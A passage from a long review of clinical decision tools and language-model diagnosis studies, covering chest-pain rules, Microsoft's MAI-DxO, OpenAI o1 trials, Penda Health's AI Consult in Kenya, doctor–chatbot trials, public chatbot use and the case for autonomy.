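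The researchers interviewed the six doctors who had used the tool most. Only one thought the time it took was a problem, but all six said it told them nothing they didn't already know, and none wanted to keep it. Corey and Merenstein based their explanation on an earlier trial, in which the tool had reduced unnecessary admissions by 30% but changed the decision for only one in 16 patients with chest pain. A doctor who judged the tool by memorable successes would rarely see one. Failures were easier to remember, because the tool could give the same probability to a patient with an obvious heart attack on the ECG and one with an old, unrelated abnormality.

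Doctors can also learn from a tool and then stop needing it. In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) gave residents at a small rural hospital pocket cards with the same tool's probabilities in alternate weeks. The residents sent 57% of patients with suspected ischemia to coronary care in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them.

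The figure had been 90% a few years earlier, but it fell to 56% before the trial began, after Green described the tool at a department conference. In interviews, residents couldn't recall the probabilities on the cards but did remember the seven findings behind them. Counting those findings and choosing coronary care for patients with more than two worked as well as the full formula.

The conference may not have caused the whole drop, because more than two years separated the first two sets of patients and the residents had changed. However, other doctors at the hospital kept sending patients to coronary care at about the old rate. If the residents did learn from the tool, a trial that switches it on and off will miss part of the benefit, because when it is off, doctors still remember what they learned. That could have happened in Lee's trial too.

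### From a valid rule to a hospital policy

In 1997 a national working group reviewed the available methods for diagnosing ischemia in emergency departments. According to Lau and colleagues, it rated the accuracy of Goldman's rule for heart attacks as excellent but did not recommend routine use, because the only trial of the rule's effect on care had found none. The first author of the group's report, Selker, had helped develop the competing tool, but the reasoning is sound. Goldman's group had good evidence that the rule was accurate in new hospitals, which it had to be for its advice to help patients there, but no evidence that doctors would act on that advice. *The Goldman algorithm revisited* notes that, nearly a decade after the 1988 test, hospitals had not widely adopted such programs.

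A large public hospital later got further by making a rule the standard of care in its emergency department, after three months of pilot testing and training. In *Impact of a Clinical Decision Rule on Hospital Triage of Patients*, Reilly, Evans and colleagues (2002) adapted a newer rule that predicted serious heart complications over the next 72 hours rather than heart attacks. Washington University (2019) traces that newer rule to a 1996 paper by Goldman's group.

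Doctors sent 36% of patients who had no major complications to an observation unit or an ordinary ward instead of a cardiac bed, up from 21%. They sent 94% of those who did have complications to cardiac beds, up from 89%, though there were too few such patients to rule out a change for the worse. The study compared 207 patients from March 1997 with 1,008 from late 1999, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Even under the new policy, doctors didn't always use the rule. They sent 38% of patients who had no complications to the less intensive beds when they used it and 27% when they didn't.

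## Language models against doctors on written cases

Language models now beat doctors on difficult written cases by a much larger margin than MYCIN had over specialists. A language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and can then answer questions in ordinary language without anyone writing rules or disease profiles for it.

The newest large comparison appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft researchers tested a system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency department patients. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the results.

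| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Published hard cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency department records | 80.3% | 46.8% |

MYCIN led the best-rated Stanford faculty member by 2.5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. MAI-DxO led by 47 points on the published cases and 34 on the emergency records, which chance can't explain. But the doctors it was compared with were all generalists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, notes that the study didn't include specialists or teams from several fields, who would normally handle cases as complex as the published ones.

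### Asking for each finding

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the test. It used 304 consecutive clinicopathological conferences published between 2017 and 2025, from the same series that INTERNIST-1's builders had used. INTERNIST-1 started with nearly all the findings, whereas the doctor or model in this test starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and is short of oxygen. The doctor or model then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis.

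A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and answers these requests. It refuses vague ones, so a doctor has to order a specific blood test rather than "blood work". At first it replied "Not Available" when the article didn't mention a test. The researchers found that this reply revealed which requests were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so they had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result instead.

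The new format tests whether a system can choose what to ask, which the 1982 test could not do. It also introduces a weakness, because the gatekeeper knows the final diagnosis and its answers could hint at it. Physicians reviewed 508 responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

Using related models could have introduced a subtler bias that is harder to rule out. The gatekeeper was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the main version of MAI-DxO ran on o3, another OpenAI model. If o4-mini invented results that fit the patterns it had learned for a disease, a closely related model might have found them easier to interpret than a doctor would.

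A third model compared each answer with the published diagnosis and scored it from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that the core disease was right and treatment would be largely the same. This judge was also o3, so it was scoring a system built on the same model. To check its scores, physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

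### Five roles for one model

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper options, and one checks for errors.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), another Chinese report, retells an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered several tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO picked out that the patient had had gastric bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C.

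That example shows what the five roles can add, but most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model. The table shows the 2025 results. The costs are rough US estimates for the visits and tests.

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
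| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, MAI-DxO's five roles raised accuracy by about 3 points and cut the cost by 40%. Part of the saving came from asking questions before ordering tests. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone named an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

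The roles raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models, and weaker models gained more. According to IT之家, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best in the 2026 version, and stronger underlying models again accounted for much of the improvement.

### What the doctors weren't allowed to use

The 19.9% in the table is the average for 21 American and British doctors, of whom 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Half had at least 12 years of experience. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models attempted all 304. The models tended to do slightly better on the recent cases, so being scored on the full set didn't favor them.

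Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and any other outside source. This was reasonable, because the original articles are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But a doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The researchers also told the doctors to finish as many cases as they could, and the doctors spent about 12 minutes on each. In MYCIN's trial, the Stanford doctors could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked.

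The 2026 study partly fixed this by letting doctors consult reference materials, and they scored 36.1%. That access may explain their 16-point lead over the 2025 group, although other differences between the two versions may have contributed.

The change made the headline claim much smaller. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) announced that MAI-DxO's rate of correct diagnoses was "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. By October 2026, Reuters was reporting that it was more than twice as accurate. The system's best score had fallen only from 85.5% to 83.2%, but the doctors' score had nearly doubled.

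Even 36% is probably well below what the right specialists would achieve. Nori and colleagues accepted that no single doctor could master such a range of diseases, and asked whether it was fairer to compare the system with one physician or a hospital team. In INTERNIST-1's test, the experts who discussed the cases got 81% of the major diagnoses right. That figure isn't directly comparable to MAI-DxO's 83%, because the cases were different and the experts were given the findings. But it suggests that a generalist working alone is a low bar for CPCs. Researchers could make a tougher comparison by giving a model the same information as each case's discussant and scoring both.

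### OpenAI's o1 in six experiments

The other major study tested a model without a panel of roles. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models, five of them with an early version called o1-preview. The team first released the work in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the title no longer included "superhuman" when *Science* published it in April 2026.

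One experiment gave o1-preview 143 clinicopathological conference cases from 2021 to 2024, each as a single text. The model listed possible diagnoses for each case, and two physicians scored the lists. The list included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and had it first in 52%. An earlier study had collected doctors' answers to 101 of these cases, and on those o1-preview was right more often than the doctors, both in its first choice and in its top ten.

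GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had already done well on such cases. On 70 cases that GPT-4 and o1-preview both attempted, GPT-4 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, compared with 88.6% for o1-preview.

Three further experiments compared o1-preview with doctors from earlier studies.

| Cases | What the score measures | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases | Perfect marks for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | Senior doctors 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
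| 5 treatment cases | Median share of points for next steps | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median share of points for diagnostic reasoning | 97% | 74% |

The doctors in the last two rows could use their ordinary reference materials, so the ban in Microsoft's first study can't explain these gaps. On the treatment cases, the model led by an estimated 48 points (confidence interval 38 to 59). But there were only five cases, and an expert panel had decided which answers earned points. A high score means agreeing with experts, as it did for MYCIN, not curing more patients.

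On the teaching cases, the model did less impressively on a measure that matters for safety, the share of dangerous, must-not-miss diagnoses included on each list. Its median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the figure for senior doctors, residents or GPT-4. Each group had 18 or fewer responses, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, a perfect mark for explaining a diagnosis does not show that the model listed every disease that could quickly kill the patient.

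In a fifth experiment, o1-preview estimated the probability of disease before and after a test result. Its estimates were about as good as GPT-4's and varied much less than those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Its estimates of the chance of cardiac ischemia after a test were substantially better than the clinicians'.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment is the most useful for judging how a model might do outside a collection of puzzle cases. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two senior internal medicine doctors each read the text in every patient's record at three stages and listed up to five diagnoses.

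Two other senior doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. They were also asked to guess whether each list came from a person or a machine, and one answered "Can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
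| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, the model was right in 51 cases, compared with 42 for Doctor 1 and 38 for Doctor 2. Its advantage was largest at this stage, when the least information was available. By admission, it led Doctor 1 by only two cases. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the third.

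Two doctors are a small sample, and both were internists rather than emergency physicians. They differed from each other by 5 to 9 points, so a third doctor might have matched the model or trailed it by 25. The result is convincing evidence that o1 could compete with competent doctors on records from one Boston hospital, but it gives only a rough idea of how far o1 leads doctors in general.

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said the main conclusion was that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The paper described the experiment as a proof of concept. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and whether someone can go home, and they may not need an exact diagnosis for any of these decisions.

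### What has improved since INTERNIST-1

These tests are much better than those of the 1970s and 1980s in several ways, including their larger size. MYCIN's blinded trial had ten cases and INTERNIST-1's had 19.

INTERNIST-1's builders also had to leave out cases that its knowledge base didn't cover. Microsoft's team used consecutive cases and excluded none for that reason. A language model has no fixed list of diseases, so it can at least attempt every case, as a doctor has to.

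Language models also read ordinary prose, so users don't have to translate a case into a fixed vocabulary the way QMR's users had to. This removes one way for the user to help or hinder the program. The Boston patients were a random sample, so they resemble the patients in the 1971 Leeds trial much more than they resemble the cases in a set of CPCs.

Every CPC still ends in a diagnosis, nearly always a serious one. Nori and colleagues pointed out that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure false alarms. This is a large gap, because most of the Leeds program's lead over the senior clinicians came from telling appendicitis apart from pain with no serious cause, a skill that CPCs can't test.

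Microsoft's emergency records should be closer to everyday practice, but they seem to come from patients a doctor had already admitted. *SDBench*, the benchmark's web page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the hospital records as similar in form to discharge summaries. Clinicians write discharge summaries once the diagnosis is settled, and may leave out symptoms that didn't help them reach it.

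As in the early trials, someone other than the model examined the patient. The gatekeeper reports what the original doctors found. Even in Boston, the model read notes by the nurses and doctors who had seen the patient. By the time of admission, those notes presumably included the emergency doctor's opinion, which may be one reason everyone's scores rose.

The doctors also had to work from text, which may have put them at a greater disadvantage than the models. Brodeur and colleagues noted that clinicians routinely use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is, and that existing studies suggest current models are weaker at reasoning about anything other than text.

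### Cases the model may already have read

A language model's training text may include the test cases and their answers, so the model could get a case right by remembering it. Researchers call this problem contamination, and the early programs mostly didn't have it. It makes the ban on searching in Microsoft's first study seem somewhat unfair to the doctors, who couldn't look up the published article that the model might have read in training.

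The *New England Journal of Medicine* keeps its cases behind a paywall, but a model may still have been trained on them. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, so researchers have to look for contamination indirectly.

The usual check for memorization compares a model's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model can't have memorized a case that appeared after that date. Brodeur's team found that o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the CPCs from before its cutoff and 73.5% of those from after it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

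That doesn't rule out memorization. The percentages imply that 109 cases came from before the cutoff and only 34 from after it. With so few recent cases, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 23-point advantage on the older cases to a 10-point disadvantage.

Suppose memorization caused the whole 6-point difference between the model's scores on older cases (79.8%) and recent ones (73.5%). Memorization helps only with cases the model would otherwise get wrong, so the model would need to have memorized the answers to about 24% of the older cases (24% of the remaining 26.5% is about 6 points). Removing the effect of even that much memorization would lower the overall score only from 78.3% to 73.5%. The score on the recent cases is therefore more informative than the significance test. It comes from a small sample, but memorization can't have inflated it.

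Microsoft's team used a similar method. They hid the 56 most recent cases from MAI-DxO's developers until the design was final, which also guarded against tuning the system to those cases. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training cutoffs. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, so memory probably didn't contribute much to its score.

Such a check goes out of date because newer models have usually trained on more recent text, so a benchmark that relies on dates needs a steady supply of new cases. The hidden cases were from 2024 and 2025. Some that were new to o3 may not have been new to GPT-5.5, which was among the best models in the 2026 study.

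Unpublished cases are a stronger safeguard. The six diagnostic cases on which o1-preview scored 97% come from the collection that Berner and colleagues used to test four commercial programs in 1994. Researchers have kept them private to prevent memorization. The model led the doctors by an estimated 20 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the evidence for a lead is borderline. GPT-4 had already scored 92%, which left little room for a newer model to do better.

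The Boston records were also private, and patient confidentiality prevents the team from releasing them. Microsoft's emergency records are available only to researchers who complete training and sign a data use agreement, so they are less likely than a journal article to end up in a model's training data. The models still beat the doctors on both sets of emergency patients. Contamination may have added a few points to the scores on published cases, but it is very unlikely to explain leads this large.

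### Changing the question

A model can also get a new case right for a bad reason. It might have learned that teaching cases tend to have rare diagnoses, or that writers mention a patient's travels only when they matter. These shortcuts would also work on a CPC published yesterday, so testing only on cases published after the model's training cutoff wouldn't expose them.

Researchers can look for them by altering the question. In the scurvy case, a researcher could change the vitamin C result to normal and add a different finding that explains the bleeding gums. A system that was following the evidence should then drop the scurvy diagnosis. If it still diagnosed scurvy, it would have been responding to the general pattern of the case. With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can replace the right option with "none of the above" and see whether the model chooses it.

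Removing information works in a similar way. If a question includes an X-ray and a model does just as well without it, the model's score is weak evidence that it can read X-rays.

A model may score lower on altered questions because the change made them harder for everyone or left them without a clear answer. "None of the above" also requires the test-taker to rule out every other option, which is a different task from recognizing the right one. Without doctors' scores on the same altered questions, it's hard to tell how much of a drop is due to the model's own weakness. A correct answer without the image isn't necessarily a sign of cheating either, because an experienced doctor can often guess what an X-ray will show from the patient's history.

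## Language models in the hands of doctors and patients

Scores on written cases don't show whether a language model helps anyone treat patients. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, which measured patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' decisions (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

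The clinics belong to Penda Health, a Nairobi social enterprise that built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The trial's patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care, or an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

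| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 patients | 17 patients |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and doesn't mention the higher raw rate.

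The estimate probably changed direction because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. If failures were more common there for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the benefit appears only after it and could still be due to chance, so the evidence is weak.

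Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate of the effect was smaller, about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The evidence on clinicians' decisions is better. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, though, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The tool made no clear difference to how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. It did reduce spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, and running the model cost 4 cents.

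### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

Much of the tool's potential benefit was lost because the officers often did not fully follow its advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert, its most serious warning. They rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

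The reviewers thought the officers' choice to follow or not follow the advice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers fully complied in 195 cases, so even if all of those choices were unjustified, at least 521 of the other 805 were too. Some officers may have had reasons that the notes didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. But a more accurate model would have done little for the patients whose clinicians ignored good advice.

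Penda had already changed the tool to make its advice easier to use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, reports that the clinics once used decision trees to give reminders about some common conditions. These rules couldn't cope with the variety of patients. Penda then tried a language model, but clinicians had to ask for its help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how they pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, one of which returned several paragraphs of feedback.

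The version in the randomised trial checked the notes automatically as the officer wrote them. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but she got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert she would have sent the boy home.

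The 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits. According to the development news site Devex, it found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. These results agree with the better notes in the randomised trial, but they too measure decisions and don't show whether patients recovered sooner.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Other trials have tested doctors on written cases, which measures their answers rather than their care of patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six hard cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

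The trial was small, and its confidence interval ran from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain, so GPT-4 may have helped doctors a little. But it didn't bring them close to the score GPT-4 got on its own.

All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had consulted GPT-4. But the researchers gave it the whole case and a prompt they had refined over several attempts, while the doctors typed whatever they thought of. Of the 25 doctors with access, 16 had used such a model less than once a month, only once or never.

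Goh's team suggested several other explanations, including that doctors stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of them. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap. Doctors earned points for writing down the findings for and against each diagnosis. A busy doctor may leave out something they know, while a model can fill in every box in seconds.

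*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors but changed how they worked with GPT-4. The doctors pasted in the whole case. The model gave its own assessment, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticized both. Some doctors saw the model's assessment before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards.

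A third team, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, tested GPT-4o with 58 doctors in Pakistan and reported the results in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, Qazi's university, says all the doctors first completed 20 hours of training that included recognizing the model's mistakes.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
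|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model's opinion second | 75% | 82% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, model's opinion first | 75% | 85% | about 90% |
| Qazi's team | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

According to *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of Everett's paper, the 75% is the initial score of the doctors who answered before seeing the model's opinion and could then revise their answers. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any benefit from thinking about the case again, as in the 1999 study of Iliad and QMR. The 85% comes from different doctors, assigned at random, so the 10-point gap is better evidence of the model's effect. The gap could still overstate that effect a little, because doctors who know they can revise an answer may put less effort into the first one.

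Everett and colleagues attributed the gain to the new way of working, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same as in Goh's trial. That is plausible, but experience and instruction may account for part of the gain. 39% of their doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh's, and a facilitator showed them how to enter the cases.

Showing the model the doctor's answer first also biased the model, even though the team had instructed it to analyze each case before considering the doctor's opinion. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen a doctor's answers. Agreement from a model that has already seen the doctor's answer should give the doctor little extra confidence.

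The Pakistani doctors gained far more than the Americans, but this doesn't show that training caused the larger gain, because the doctors without the model had received the same training. The Pakistani doctors' low starting score left them more room for improvement. A trial would have to give the model to both trained and untrained doctors to find out what the training added.

Models may also help doctors choose what to do next. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to answer five cases about treatment and testing with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* puts the gain in that trial at 6.5 percentage points. Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, which could explain some of the gain.

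### Patients who ask a chatbot

Members of the public had more trouble using language models than doctors did. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to imagine themselves in written scenarios. Participants had to name medical conditions that might explain each scenario and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, most often a search engine or a health website.

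The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People who used a language model were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who didn't. They did no better at choosing where to seek care, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

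Part of the loss happened because participants told the models too little. Bean's team read 30 conversations and found that participants began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. People without medical training often don't know which details matter, which is partly why doctors ask questions.

The models also gave inconsistent replies. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

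The largest loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right, so participants picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance.

These models are more than two years old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 for a survey, and someone with a real headache might read the replies more carefully. Neither point explains why people with a search engine did better than those with a model, since both groups had the same pay and the same scenarios.

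Ordinary tests would not have predicted the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where participants using them scored below 20%. The team also had a language model play the patient in place of the participants. This simulated patient named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, but how well it did in each scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. Developers who test a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the scenarios where people need the most help.

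### A chatbot that takes the history

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) asks patients for the information it needs. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, uses the list to choose its next question, and then summarizes the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. This addresses the problem Bean's team observed of users failing to mention important symptoms.

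*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live, ready to stop it, and the patient's own clinician received the transcript before the visit. The study measured safety, satisfaction and the quality of AMIE's answers, but not whether AMIE improved patients' health. It had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE.

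The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, though they stepped in with comments three times. This is encouraging, but if 3% of conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97^100). The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and patients whose records didn't list English as their main language.

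AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who later saw a clinician, and ranked it first for 55. The researchers took the final diagnosis from patients' records eight weeks later. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, and it often rested on the judgment of a clinician who could have read AMIE's list. If the list influenced some clinicians, AMIE was partly graded against its own suggestions. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these 52 patients, but their complaints may have been easier to diagnose.

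Other doctors, who didn't know which answers were AMIE's, rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison was unequal because the clinicians had examined the patient and had access to AMIE's transcript. However, in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary.

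### Relying on it too much

Doctors can also follow a model too readily. In Everett's trial, among doctors who saw the model's opinion second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also reported signs of over-reliance when doctors received suggestions while still talking to the patient.

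By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. In the randomised trial, some patients talked to the chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than chance. That counts against wholesale copying, but the notes would look the same if specialists had ignored the chatbot.

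At Penda's clinics, too little reliance on the advice was probably a bigger problem than too much. Of every 1,000 pieces of advice, an officer who followed every red alert would have acted on about 918 that were good or mostly good and about 42 that were bad. But one dangerous drug recommendation could outweigh many small improvements, so a clinic would want officers to check most carefully the advice that could hurt someone.

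Doctors who use a model for years might also get worse at working without one. Agweyu and colleagues raised this concern, but their trial couldn't test it because it lasted about three months and didn't take the tool away from officers who had used it. The trials by Goh, Everett and Qazi tested doctors for little more than an hour each.

The older trials offer only indirect evidence about loss of skill. In Leeds, the improvement in doctors' performance shrank after the trial ended, but this doesn't show that they became worse than they were before it. The residents in Green and Mehr's study seem to have learned from the heart attack tool which findings mattered and kept using them without it. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would need to test doctors unaided before they get a model and again after long use, and compare them with doctors who never had one.

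### Should the model work alone?

In all three trials of doctors in the table above, the model alone scored higher on average than the doctors using it. One response is to improve how doctors and the model work together, as Everett's team tried to do, and the other is to take the doctor out of the decision.

To justify the doctor's time on grounds of accuracy, a doctor and model together have to outperform either one alone. Everett's doctors didn't clearly do so, although the difference between their scores and the model's could be chance. The Pakistani trial is more encouraging. LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi said these involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. If doctors could identify those cases in advance, they could decide those themselves and accept the model's answer in the rest. Researchers could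 test this by randomly assigning patients to a doctor, a model, or both, and checking whether the pair outperformed the model on new patients.

The argument for letting a model act without a doctor's check is that each added step can lose a right answer. If the model is right more often than the doctor who checks it, the doctor's changes may do more harm than good. The reviewers in Agweyu's study thought that many officers had been wrong to disregard the tool.

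But clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts, as in the earlier tests on written cases. Goh and colleagues therefore warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Without a doctor, patients must also supply the facts and act on the reply themselves, which is where the models in Bean's study failed.

A model that treats patients by itself also has to avoid intervening when no care is needed. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. A score for diagnosis alone doesn't measure that cost.

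The evidence for autonomy would therefore have to come from studies in which the model itself questions real patients, including many with nothing seriously wrong. Researchers would need to track the patients' health and costs. To be reasonably confident that serious mistakes happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, they would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a serious mistake. A supervisor could watch at first, as in Boston, but the researchers would have to count every intervention as a failure of the model.

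How good a model must be depends on what patients would otherwise get. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI might have its biggest impact by giving people timely access to care. Someone who can't see a clinician might benefit from a model that is worse than a doctor if it is better than searching the web. The models in Bean's study didn't meet even that standard, so a trial of an autonomous model for such patients should include a group who use a search engine.

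## What a task win says about general capability

In the 1979 trial, judges approved of 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions for ten meningitis patients. A reader could conclude that the program was good at treating meningitis, that it was good at treating infections, or that it could reason in general, but each broader conclusion requires more assumptions.

| Claim | What it adds to the assumptions |
|---|---|
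| MYCIN scored 65% on these ten cases | – |
| It chooses drugs well for meningitis | The ten cases represent meningitis fairly, and the judges' approval is a good guide to the right drug |
| It is good at treating infections | Skill with meningitis carries over to other infections, and to the parts of treatment other than drugs |
| It is generally capable | The same ability works in fields that have nothing to do with infection |

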